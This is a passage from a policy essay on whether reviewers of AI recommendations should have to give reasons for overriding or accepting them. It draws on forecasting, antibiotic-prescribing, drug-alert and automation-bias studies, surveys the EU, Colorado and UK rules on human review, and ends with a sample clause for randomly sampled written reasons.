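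An outsider can most easily check how many clicks it takes to accept or reject a recommendation, counting from the moment it appears. They can also look for a preselected "accept" button, or a way to accept 50 recommendations at once when reviewers must reject them one by one. The count should continue until the case leaves the reviewer's desk, because a single click on "accept" may lead to more work elsewhere, as it does in IPIC.

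A text box may be compulsory when a reviewer rejects the AI's recommendation but optional or missing when they accept it. A minimum length makes the duty to give reasons heavier, and a menu of ready-made reasons makes it lighter unless the reviewer's actual reason isn't on the list. Two boxes of the same size can still require unequal effort if the one for acceptances is already filled in.

Unequal approval requirements can be harder to see, because the reviewer's own screen may show only a "submit" button. Suppose an insurer's software predicts that a patient will need 17 days in a nursing home after an operation. A case manager who stops payment on day 17 can close the file alone, but one who thinks the patient needs 24 days has to send the request to a medical director, who may take two days to answer and ask for more records. The insurer's manual might still truthfully state that the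 case manager is free to disagree with the prediction. An outsider should ask who else has to sign, how long they usually take and whether they ever see cases where the case manager agreed with the prediction.

A search for one-sided duties should also cover staff appraisals. If the insurer scores case managers on how close their patients' stays are to the predicted length, every override counts against them, even if the appraisal doesn't contain the word "override". That could discourage overrides much more than a text box asking for reasons. The pressure would also remain if case managers had to give reasons for agreeing, because they would still lose marks for disagreeing.

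The last thing to check is whether reviewers can undo an acceptance as easily as a rejection. IPIC allows more time to change a rejection, which Privacy International counts as a push towards acceptance. The extra time could at first encourage rejections, since a hesitant official may be more willing to reject a recommendation if they can reverse the decision later. But it also means that late corrections mostly change rejections to acceptances.

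Suppose officials accept 900 recommendations and reject 100. A week later, they change their minds about 5% of each, which is 45 acceptances and five rejections. If they can still change only the rejections, the log will end up with 95 rejections. If they could change both, it would have 140.

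## Knowing when a demand for reasons improves decisions

Requiring people to explain an override can improve their decisions. It made people more accurate in a forecasting experiment and reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions in a large randomised trial. In both settings, people had been overriding sound recommendations too often, and anyone with a good reason could state it in a line. The requirement has helped much less with drug-safety alerts, where doctors see a stream of warnings and often give no real reason for dismissing them.

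### Forecasters who change too much

Many companies predict demand for their products with statistical software and then let a forecaster adjust the result. The software has past sales figures but no information about next month's promotion, so some adjustments are valuable. *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1998) reviewed 47 studies and concluded that adding human judgment generally helps when experts know the product or market, and does harm when the judgment is biased or unstructured.

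*Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (Goodwin, 2000) tested three ways to help people use statistical forecasts better. One made the statistical forecast the default, so people had to explicitly request a change. Another required them to record a reason for any change. In the third, people entered an adjustment, such as "add 50", instead of a new forecast. The first two methods led people to make better use of the statistical forecasts and improved accuracy. The third was less successful.

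The duty to record a reason is one-sided because it applies only to people who change the recommendation. Here it came without the stricter appeals and narrower grounds that accompanied it in federal sentencing. It may have discouraged good changes as well as bad ones, but since accuracy improved, it must have prevented more harm than it caused. However, accuracy also improved when people had to request a change but did not have to give a reason. The benefit may therefore have come from the extra step rather than from having to think of a reason. If so, an "Are you sure?" button might work as well and require less writing.

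Forecasters in real companies seem to adjust forecasts too often. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies, where staff adjusted 75% of forecasts on average. At the three companies that weren't retailers, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 points, and more than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. Allowing only downward adjustments would have reduced the error by over 20 points.

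Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because senior managers will notice if a large adjustment goes wrong, so forecasters make one only when they have good information. Requiring a written reason might also help, because writing one takes about as much effort for a small change as for a large one, which should discourage small, pointless changes first. But federal judges didn't respond this way in 2003, when the average size of their reductions hardly changed.

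Fildes and Goodwin advise forecasters never to adjust without an explicit, recorded reason, but they didn't test this advice. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, yet none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Requiring just any reason may not be enough, because the forecasters could explain almost everything and would have had no trouble supplying one. For example, they explained a rise in sales before a price increase by saying that customers were stocking up, and the lack of a rise before the previous increase by saying that high interest rates had put customers off. A stricter standard, such as naming a coming event that the software doesn't know about, might have stopped more of them from adjusting.

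Clear reasons could also have resolved a misunderstanding at the fourth company, a retailer, where upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. Its forecasters were often estimating how much stock to hold to avoid running out, not how much customers would probably buy. Before an agency concludes that its reviewers' overrides are bad, it should check that the reviewers were answering the same question as the AI system.

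### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

Antibiotics don't work against viral infections such as colds and flu, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. In a trial published in 2016, Meeker and colleagues randomly assigned 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles to one or more of three measures, or to none. Under the first, "accountable justification", clinicians were asked to write a reason when they prescribed an antibiotic that guidelines advised against. Under the second, "peer comparison", they received monthly emails comparing their prescribing with that of the clinicians who had the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing. Under the third, they received suggestions for other treatments. Everyone, including the control group, was taught about the guidelines.

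Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in the practices that required reasons, and by about 11 percentage points in the control practices. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, therefore puts the effect of the requirement at 7.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). More than half of the fall would apparently have happened without the requirement, perhaps because of the education, a longer trend or the knowledge that researchers were watching.

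Most of the effect disappeared after the prompts stopped. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, an article from a University of Minnesota news service on infectious diseases, gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing over the following year:

| | When the measures ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
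| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between the justification group and the control group shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. The peer comparison group still did significantly better than the control group. The researchers suggested that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, while the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of clinicians' self-image. Debra Goff, a pharmacist not involved in the study, attributed the emails' effect to physicians being competitive and not wanting to be a "low performer".

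The text box seems to have changed what doctors did while it was on the screen more than it changed their habits. That doesn't matter much to an agency that plans to keep its box, but the agency shouldn't expect the box to train its reviewers.

### What was unusual about the antibiotic prompt

The prompt differed from an ordinary text box in several ways. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes the version in an earlier pilot, which used the same methods. The alert summarised the guideline for the patient's diagnosis and stated that the clinician's justification would go into the patient's record, where colleagues could see it. If clinicians typed nothing, the record would say "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If they cancelled the prescription, they didn't have to write anything. The software also suppressed the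 alert for patients whose chronic illnesses exempted them from the guideline, so clinicians mostly had to give reasons when the guideline was likely to be right.

Clinicians also can't have seen the prompt very often for these conditions. The follow-up year included 7,489 visits for infections that didn't call for antibiotics, or about 30 per clinician if all 248 were still taking part. At the original prescribing rate of 23%, each clinician would have seen about seven prompts that year, as many as some benefits caseworkers would see in a morning.

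In the pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell et al., 2016), prescribing for conditions that don't need antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but it didn't fall significantly more among clinicians who had to give reasons. The systematic review gives an odds ratio of 0.98, or almost no difference. However, the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the requirement could have halved the odds of a prescription or doubled them. The pilot was too small to contradict the later trial, but it does show how far prescribing can fall from causes other than having to give reasons.

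The main trial's measure of success also suits antibiotics better than it would suit most AI recommendations. The trial counted every antibiotic prescribed for these conditions as inappropriate, so fewer overrides meant better prescribing by definition. Fewer overrides of an AI system could instead mean that more of its mistakes go uncorrected. For example, a caseworker who accepted every refusal the system recommended would let all its wrongful refusals stand.

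Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, distinguish between accountability that makes people better at telling cases apart and accountability that merely changes how much evidence they want before they act. The antibiotic results could come entirely from the second effect. That was enough to improve prescribing for colds, but an agency whose AI system makes a fair number of mistakes also needs its reviewers to recognise those mistakes.

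### Drug-safety alerts

Prescribing software also warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and some systems demand a reason before the doctor can proceed. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. A 2007 study by Amy Grizzle and colleagues analysed about 292,000 overrides at six medical centres for American veterans. The software required a reason for overriding a warning about a critical interaction, but 53% of the responses amounted to "no reason provided". Only 20% of the reasons for overriding critical warnings were useful to the pharmacists who checked the prescriptions.

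These figures show that a compulsory text box doesn't guarantee a reason, but they can't establish whether the requirement changed what doctors prescribed, because there was no comparison group that didn't have to give reasons.

In the antibiotic trial, a missing reason produced a very similar phrase in the patient's record, but doctors there apparently wanted to avoid it, while doctors using this system didn't mind it. One likely explanation is that doctors who see several prompts in a morning learn the fastest way past them, while those who see only a few a year can think about each one. Leaving the reason out also stops being embarrassing if half of all doctors do it.

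Many of the overrides may have been right, too. Two of the most common answers were that the patient had already been taking the combination and that someone was monitoring the patient. These are sensible reasons to go ahead, and a doctor who has to enter them repeatedly will reasonably conclude that the alerts are poorly targeted. The high override rate for drug alerts is therefore weak evidence that doctors are careless.

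### When accountability makes people think

Having to answer for a decision can reduce bias, have no effect on it or make it worse. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research to find out when each happens. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, summarised the findings in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017). He said that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical, and that most forms don't improve judgment.

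A demand for reasons helps when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and when they aren't under pressure to defend something they have already said or done. It also helps if they respect the audience and think it is well informed and cares about accuracy, but don't know its views. Since they can't guess what the audience wants to hear, they try to anticipate objections from all sides, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism.

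Without these features, accountability can backfire. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards its view, sometimes without noticing. People who have already committed themselves put most of their effort into working out why they were right and their critics wrong, which makes them more rigid. And people who consider the audience illegitimate may assert their views more strongly or stop trying.

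An ordinary override box meets some of these conditions but not others. Reviewers who have used the software for a day know in advance that clicking "reject" will bring up a request for a reason. But the audience's view is easy to guess. If the office has bought an AI system and the system recommends refusing a claim, the caseworker can expect that refusing will need less defending than approving. The caseworker also writes the reason after choosing to override, so it may be the best available defence of the decision rather than an honest account of how they reached it.

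*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes laboratory experiments in which people generally judged better when they had to answer for how they made a decision than for how it turned out. For example, they were less likely to keep investing in a failing project and better at estimating probabilities. But the paper points out that participants usually didn't know which methods their evaluators favoured, whereas employees usually do and may follow the approved method even when it is inadequate. A caseworker who learns that "new medical evidence" always satisfies the manager will look for new medical evidence, and may stop raising other objections.

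The tone of the request may also matter. In many of the experiments, researchers promised participants an interview about their reasoning, which Patil and colleagues suspect made participants feel valued. A compulsory text box is less likely to have that effect. They point out that changing a word or two can turn a polite request into a demand, though researchers have not fully investigated how such changes affect decisions. An agency could easily test this by showing half of its reviewers "What did the system miss?" and the other half "Justify your rejection".

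Conformity also appears outside the usual laboratory tasks. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Accountability can even make people pay more attention to weak evidence, according to research that Tetlock and Mellers cite. This is worrying for bail courts because, in the mid-Atlantic city described earlier, the judges who made poor overrides gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. A judge who has to write down a reason might seize on an address that would otherwise have mattered less.

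These findings also complicate the advice to have reviewers record their own answer before seeing the recommendation, which should reduce anchoring. Armstrong and Collopy describe an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people made a forecast, then saw a statistical one. They gave too much weight to their own forecast, even when they had information showing it had been inaccurate. They seemed reluctant to abandon a number they had written down. Recording an answer first can still be worthwhile, since in two other experiments people's forecasts became more accurate after they saw the statistical one. But it may work better if the first answer stays private and reviewers don't have to defend it.

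### Answering for agreement as well

Most of the evidence so far concerns people who override too much. Oversight can also fail in the opposite way, when people accept recommendations they could have recognised as wrong.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that shows how easily people follow a computer's wrong instructions. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid that told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

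The students thought the aid was right only about 82% of the time on average, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so overrating it doesn't explain why they followed it. They either didn't check the instruments or didn't act on them. An agency therefore can't prevent automation bias just by telling reviewers that the AI system makes mistakes. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

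In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer errors of this kind when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants were as accountable for following a wrong instruction as for ignoring a right one. If they had only needed to give reasons for disagreeing, they would not have had to explain why they followed a wrong instruction.

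The result may not apply to experienced professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had glass-cockpit pilots fly simulated flights and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots both feel more responsible and check more. Perhaps the pilots already felt so responsible for their flying that a researcher's instructions added little.

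If that's right, accountability should most help reviewers who feel little responsibility, such as a temporary caseworker who will never hear from the claimant again. But in the earlier model, ten minutes of writing was also most likely to deter that caseworker from overriding. Requiring reasons only for overrides could therefore lead the reviewers who would gain most from having to think to accept the recommendation instead.

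Few experiments seem to have tested requiring people to give written reasons when they respond to modern AI advice. *Think Before You Accept* still has the best result on a reviewer's main job, which is telling good recommendations from bad ones. It found that having to justify their choices made students warier of flawed suggestions but not of sound ones. No study has shown that this effect would last through a working week.

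Other attempts to improve people's use of AI advice have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The interventions helped in seven cases, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. They varied widely, so the review provides little evidence about written reasons in particular. Still, fewer than half helped, so an agency can't assume that a sensible-looking change to a reviewer's screen will work. Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices, who may respond differently from people who do the job every day.

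### What the successes have in common

Requiring reasons worked in Goodwin's experiment and the antibiotic trial, where many overrides had been bad. Goodwin was trying to correct a known tendency to change reliable forecasts unnecessarily, and the antibiotic prompt appeared mainly where the guideline was likely to be right. With drug alerts, many overrides seem to have been justified, so the requirement mostly burdened doctors who were making the right decision. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city resemble the first two cases, since most of their overrides were no better than chance. An agency can't assume that its reviewers are like these judges, but it can recheck a sample of past overrides to find out.

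In both successes, a good reason was also short and specific. A forecaster can write "promotion in March", and a doctor can name the symptom that makes a bacterial infection likely. It's much harder to explain why a woman's distress at losing her job is worth $50,000 rather than $6,250. That may be why asking administrative law judges to explain their awards did not reduce anchoring. Many overrides in benefits offices and courts rest on a general impression of a person, which is also hard to put into a short, specific reason.

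Having someone read the reasons seems to help but isn't enough. Colleagues could see the antibiotic justifications, and doctors presumably value their colleagues' good opinion. But pharmacists could also read the reasons for overriding drug alerts, and most of those reasons were still useless. A reader isn't always necessary either, because people in Goodwin's experiment became more accurate when they only had to request a change. The total burden looks more important. It is reasonable to require a proper sentence when a prompt appears a few times a year, but when it appears all day, people enter whatever is quickest to type.

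These conditions are a reasonable guess, not an established rule, because they come from a handful of studies that differ in many other ways. The evidence is clearer on when each kind of duty helps. The one-sided duties that worked were used where people were overriding too much. In the two experiments where people got better at rejecting a computer's wrong advice, *Think Before You Accept* and the one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, they had to answer for their decisions more generally, including decisions to agree. An agency worried that its reviewers accept too much has little reason to expect help from a text box that opens only when they click "reject".

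## Drafting the rule within current law

Current law leaves an agency fairly free to decide when reviewers must give reasons. The main laws on human review in the European Union, Britain and Colorado call for a reviewer who can reject an AI system's recommendation, but none requires the reviewer to explain an override or an acceptance. The laws do give organisations some incentive to show that a review was real, which is hardest when the reviewer agreed with the AI. For most offices, the best choice is probably to require reasons in a small random sample of cases, at the same rate for overrides and acceptances. If reviewers override one recommendation in ten, requiring reasons in 5% of all cases takes about half as much staff time as requiring them for every override.

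### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require anyone to explain why they overrode or accepted an output. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the article's requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

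In one situation, the article makes it harder to accept the AI's output than to reject it. If a system remotely identifies someone from their face or another biometric feature, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Ignoring the match requires no confirmation. Legislators were presumably more worried about false matches than missed ones. A drafter could copy this rule wherever wrongly following the AI would do more harm than wrongly rejecting it.

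Knowing about automation bias is probably not enough to protect against it. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Physicians who could consult an AI with accurate suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose AI suggestions contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped, but bad advice still affected physicians who had taken it.

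Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but they can then ask for human intervention and contest the decision. EU regulators say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all relevant data. Organisations should record how much human involvement a process has and at what stage, but they don't have to record reasons in each case.

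Deference can therefore change the legal status of a decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. A bank whose staff nearly always follow the score might still be subject to Article 22, even if they sign off on each loan.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 to AI that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. After an adverse decision, the person affected can ask for "meaningful human review", as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override, must consider the primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". These requirements apply to the reviewer, not to the person who made the first decision.

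Neither person has to give reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. But within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the organisation must send a plain-language description of the decision and the AI's role in it. The organisation must therefore send a notice if a recruiter follows a recommendation to reject an applicant, but not if the recruiter overrides it and offers the job. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. Those rules also depend on whether a person with authority analysed the output and other relevant information, and they don't require that person to give reasons either way.

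The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report on AI regulation in September 2026. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its conclusion that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that an override provides little assurance if the organisation discourages its use in practice. The committee's report makes recommendations to the government and doesn't change the law.

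| Text | Reasons for overriding? | Reasons for accepting? | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | No, though two people must confirm a remote biometric match | Ability to override; awareness of automation bias |
| GDPR, Article 22, and guidelines | No | No | A reviewer with authority and competence who considers all the data |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | No | No, but an adverse outcome requires a notice | On request, a reviewer who doesn't default to the output |
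| Colorado rules, November 2026 | No | No, but evidence of independent review helps the organisation | Proof, if the organisation denies that the AI influenced it |
| UK committee report | No | No | An informed and independent reviewer (recommendation only) |

### Whether Colorado's presumption rewards writing down agreement

The Colorado attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that give employers a reason to document their acceptance of AI recommendations. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, quotes the main provisions. If an AI system ranks, scores or recommends people, and the employer reviews its output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision. The employer must then provide the notices and human review unless it can rebut the presumption.

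Rebutting the presumption requires evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but a record of the interviews and samples can probably rebut it. A manager who looks only at a ranked list and hires the top name does not have this defence.

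Another item on the list is evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the AI's output. An override is therefore itself evidence of independence, while an employer who followed the AI needs other evidence. So the presumption encourages employers to keep records when they follow the AI, at least if they turn somebody down. They would document the review, such as which files the manager opened and for how long, but wouldn't need to explain why the recommendation was right.

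The incentive may be weak because admitting that the law applies could be less work than documenting each rejection. Suppose an employer rejects 950 of 1,000 applicants. Spending five minutes on a record of each rejection would take 79 hours. If the employer instead sends automatic notices, and 2% of the rejected applicants ask for a 45-minute review, the reviews would take about 14 hours. Another option, which the law firm Proskauer advises employers to consider, is to change how they use their tools so that the law doesn't apply. For instance, an employer could show the score only after the decision is final, though the score would then be of little use in hiring.

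The list might also encourage token overrides. An employer could keep a file of decisions that went against the AI, but a few disagreements don't show that anybody read the other applications.

It is too early to know how employers will respond. According to Staney, the adopted rules aren't yet final, and a court order in a case brought by the AI company xAI has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the Act, states that until 2030 the attorney general must give organisations 60 days to fix any fixable violation before taking action.

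### One-sided, two-sided or triggered by the outcome

Requiring reasons only for overrides adds little work, but it suits only an office whose reviewers override too often. The requirement probably doesn't breach Article 14 of the EU AI Act by itself, since reviewers can still override after filling in a text box. Requiring a page-long form and a supervisor's signature would be harder to defend. Privacy International's complaint about IPIC, the Home Office tool, may show whether a regulator considers the unequal burden unfair.

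A two-sided duty removes most of the difference in effort but requires far more writing.

Colorado's notices suggest the outcome as a third trigger. A benefits office could require reasons for every refusal and none for a grant, whatever the AI recommended. In the earlier model, with *L* at 10 points, no additional blame and writing effort at two points, a caseworker under this rule would override a recommended refusal once they thought it 40% likely to be wrong. Under a one-sided duty, the threshold would be 60%.

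Requiring written reasons for refusals but not for grants makes sense if wrongly refusing a claim is worse than wrongly paying one. Refused claimants also need the reasons in order to appeal, so the reasons are useful even if nobody in the office reads them. But caseworkers would be tempted to pay doubtful claims to avoid the writing. And when the AI recommends a grant, a caseworker who suspects fraud would have to write reasons for refusing it.

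### Every case or a random sample

Requiring reasons in every case gives each claimant the same protection and leaves a complete record. But a caseworker who has to explain 40 decisions a day will soon start using a stock phrase. If reasons were required only in a 5% sample of cases, the same caseworker would write about two explanations a day and might write them properly.

Sampling also keeps the burden equal for accepting and overriding. If writing a reason is a burden of 2 points and the caseworker has a 5% chance of having to write one, the expected burden is 0.1 points either way.

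The software should draw the sample just after the reviewer enters a decision and before the next file opens. If the screen announced at the start that a case needed reasons, the reviewer could read that file carefully and skim the other 19. If the request came a week later, the reviewer would have forgotten the file and need to reconstruct the reasons. People asked for reasons after deciding tend to defend what they have already done, so reviewers should be free to change the decision as they write.

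A 5% chance of having to explain a decision may not make people think about the decisions they are never asked to explain. The students in *Think Before You Accept* knew they had to justify their choices, whereas a caseworker may gamble on not being asked.

A random draw can also miss rare types of case. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI, handles this by taking up to two events from every category, then allocating the remaining places in proportion to category size. An office could do the same for unusual kinds of claim, but it shouldn't do so for overrides, even when they are rare. If it sampled half of the overrides and 5% of the acceptances, the expected burden of writing would be 1 point for an override and 0.1 for an acceptance, making the duty one-sided again.

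### Free text or categories

A menu of reasons takes a second to use and produces figures that a manager can compare from month to month. But reviewers whose reason isn't listed will pick the nearest one, and those in a hurry will pick a vague category, as seems to have happened with "judicial discretion" in Virginia. Free text can reveal a fault that nobody anticipated when designing the menu, but it takes longer and is hardest for reviewers who write slowly or in a second language. Counting free-text reasons is much less of a problem now that language models can sort thousands of comments.

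The clinicians in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* use a form that combines the two. They mark "yes", "no" or "uncertain" for whether a decision contains an error that needs correcting, and record the type of failure and the clinical reason. The "uncertain" option would be worth copying, because a log of accepts and rejects doesn't show whether a reviewer who accepted a recommendation was sure it was right or had doubts. An office could add an "accept with doubts" button to identify which recommendations to recheck first.

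An office that uses categories should check whether its caseworkers apply them consistently. In a pilot for the audit, all ten clinicians rated the same 50 errors to measure how much they agreed. If ten caseworkers labelled the same 50 old overrides and chose different categories for most of them, the office's monthly totals would mean very little.

### Who reads the reasons, and whether they can punish

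Somebody has to read the reasons, or reviewers will stop taking them seriously. If that reader can discipline reviewers, they will probably write more carefully and make fewer reckless overrides. But the threat of discipline also raises *b*, the extra blame for a mistaken override, and outsiders may already impose plenty of that extra blame.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on simulated malpractice trials in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Mock jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI system had flagged the problem (72.9% in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case) than if it had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer sided with the patient if they learned the AI's error rate. The radiologists were wrong in every case, so the result shows how people judge mistaken overrides but doesn't measure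 how often overrides are mistaken. Still, a doctor who knows about this result has a reason to order another scan instead of trusting their own reading.

A written reason could help or hurt the radiologist in such a trial. It shows that they considered the AI's warning, but it also gives the patient's lawyer a record that they dismissed it.

The best person to read the reasons is probably a quality officer outside the reviewer's line management, who can correct a decision but doesn't write the reviewer's appraisal. Deliberate or repeated carelessness can go through the ordinary disciplinary process. The officer should know the AI's error rate, as some of the jurors did, but should judge the reasons without knowing what the AI recommended. Otherwise, the AI's apparent support may make a weak reason for agreeing seem adequate, when the same reason for disagreeing would seem thin.

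### What standard a reason must meet

Under the lowest standard, any reason is enough, so a reviewer can just type "professional judgment". The highest standard would require a reviewer to convince a supervisor that the AI was wrong. That would stop some bad overrides, but also many good ones, because a reviewer often can't tell how a language model reached its answer.

A workable middle standard would require the reviewer to cite one fact from the file, say where to find it, and explain how it supports the decision. "The March payslip on page 6 shows her income is below the limit" would pass. "I agree with the assessment" and "the system is unreliable" would both fail. The reviewer has to justify the decision but doesn't have to explain what is wrong with the software. This standard also fits Colorado's requirement that a reviewer consider primary evidence.

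The objection to requiring reasons is that some sound decisions rest on an overall impression. A caseworker who finds a claimant credible can usually give a specific reason, such as an account that stayed the same in three interviews. If they can't, the rule shouldn't force them to cite a weak fact just because it is easy to find. They could write that the decision rests on an impression and explain what gave them that impression, and the quality officer could then review the file more closely.

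### Whether reviewers judge before seeing the AI's answer

Bennett proposes that judges form a view before reading the recommended sentencing range. The most recent direct test of this approach with AI recommendations found no benefit, although one would expect it to work there too. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 18 final-year medical students and 30 practising physicians to two groups. All classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. One group saw the AI's answer before giving their own, while the other answered first and could change their answers after seeing the AI's.

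The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy with each block of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, participants could be right only by overriding the AI. Those who saw the AI's answer first got 65% right, while those who judged for themselves first got 52%. Over the whole experiment, the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

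The second group heard about equally well in all four blocks, judging by the accuracy of the answers they gave before seeing the AI's. But as the AI got worse, they changed correct answers to agree with it. Their confidence in their own judgment fell faster than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

This study is not enough to conclude that judging first does harm. Each group had only 24 people, the participants had no patient to examine, and in the last block the researchers mismatched the sounds and the pictures, which may have confused them. Other evidence suggests that the order matters little. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion.

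Judging first can also cause problems. When the AI shares the reviewer's mistake, its agreement looks like independent confirmation. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists became more attached to a wrong estimate when the AI's estimate matched it. Reviewers may also keep a wrong first answer when the AI disagrees, since *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people keep giving weight to their own assessment even though the AI is often more accurate.

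Physicians in the heart-sound experiment did not have to explain why they changed their answers. A rule could require a reason whenever a reviewer drops a first answer to agree with the AI, which is the step where the physicians went wrong. This requirement is untested, and it would do harm if the AI were usually right. The evidence doesn't justify making every reviewer judge routine cases before seeing the AI's answer. An agency might still require this for a few cases, because comparing first and final answers shows how often reviewers give up correct ones. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that judging first may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes more time.

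### When an AI can draft the reason

A language model can now write a fluent, specific paragraph in seconds to justify either accepting or overriding an AI recommendation. If only overrides require reasons, this is an improvement in one respect, because the effort of writing no longer deters good overrides.

But the office loses most of what it wanted from the reasons. A reviewer who clicks "draft" doesn't have to think, and the draft will cite page 6 of the file whether or not the reviewer has opened it. A supervisor can no longer take a careful explanation as a sign that the reviewer cared about the case. Drafts may also increase agreement. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

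Having reviewers write before the AI does can preserve some of the value. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, clinicians who offer a correction write it before they see any version drafted by a model. An office could likewise have reviewers enter the fact and the page number themselves, then let the AI tidy the grammar or translate, which would also help those who struggle with writing.

Under Colorado's Act, a tool used solely to draft or summarise information for human review doesn't count as automated decision-making technology. But when a rejected applicant requests a human review, AI "may not assist" in it, according to the November rules that Staney quotes. An employer who uses one form for both the original decision and the requested review would have to switch off the drafting tool for the review.

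A ban on AI drafting is hard to enforce because reviewers can use AI on their phones. A short conversation is a better check. The quality officer could sample 50 cases and spend two minutes on each, asking the reviewer what decided it. A reviewer who hadn't read the file would have difficulty answering. The conversations would take less than four hours of staff time in total, counting both the officer and the reviewers.

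### A sample clause and its cost

The following clause is for an office that has no evidence that its reviewers override too much:

1. A reviewer may accept, change or reject any recommendation. None of these choices needs another person's approval.
2. After a reviewer enters a decision, the software selects 5% of cases at random, at the same rate whether or not the reviewer followed the recommendation.
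3. In a selected case, the reviewer writes reasons before opening the next file, and may change the decision while doing so.
4. The reasons must name a fact from the file, say where it is, and explain how it supports the decision. If the decision rests on an overall impression, the reviewer says so and describes what gave rise to it. Agreement with the system is not a reason.
5. The reviewer writes the reasons first. Software may then correct or translate the wording.
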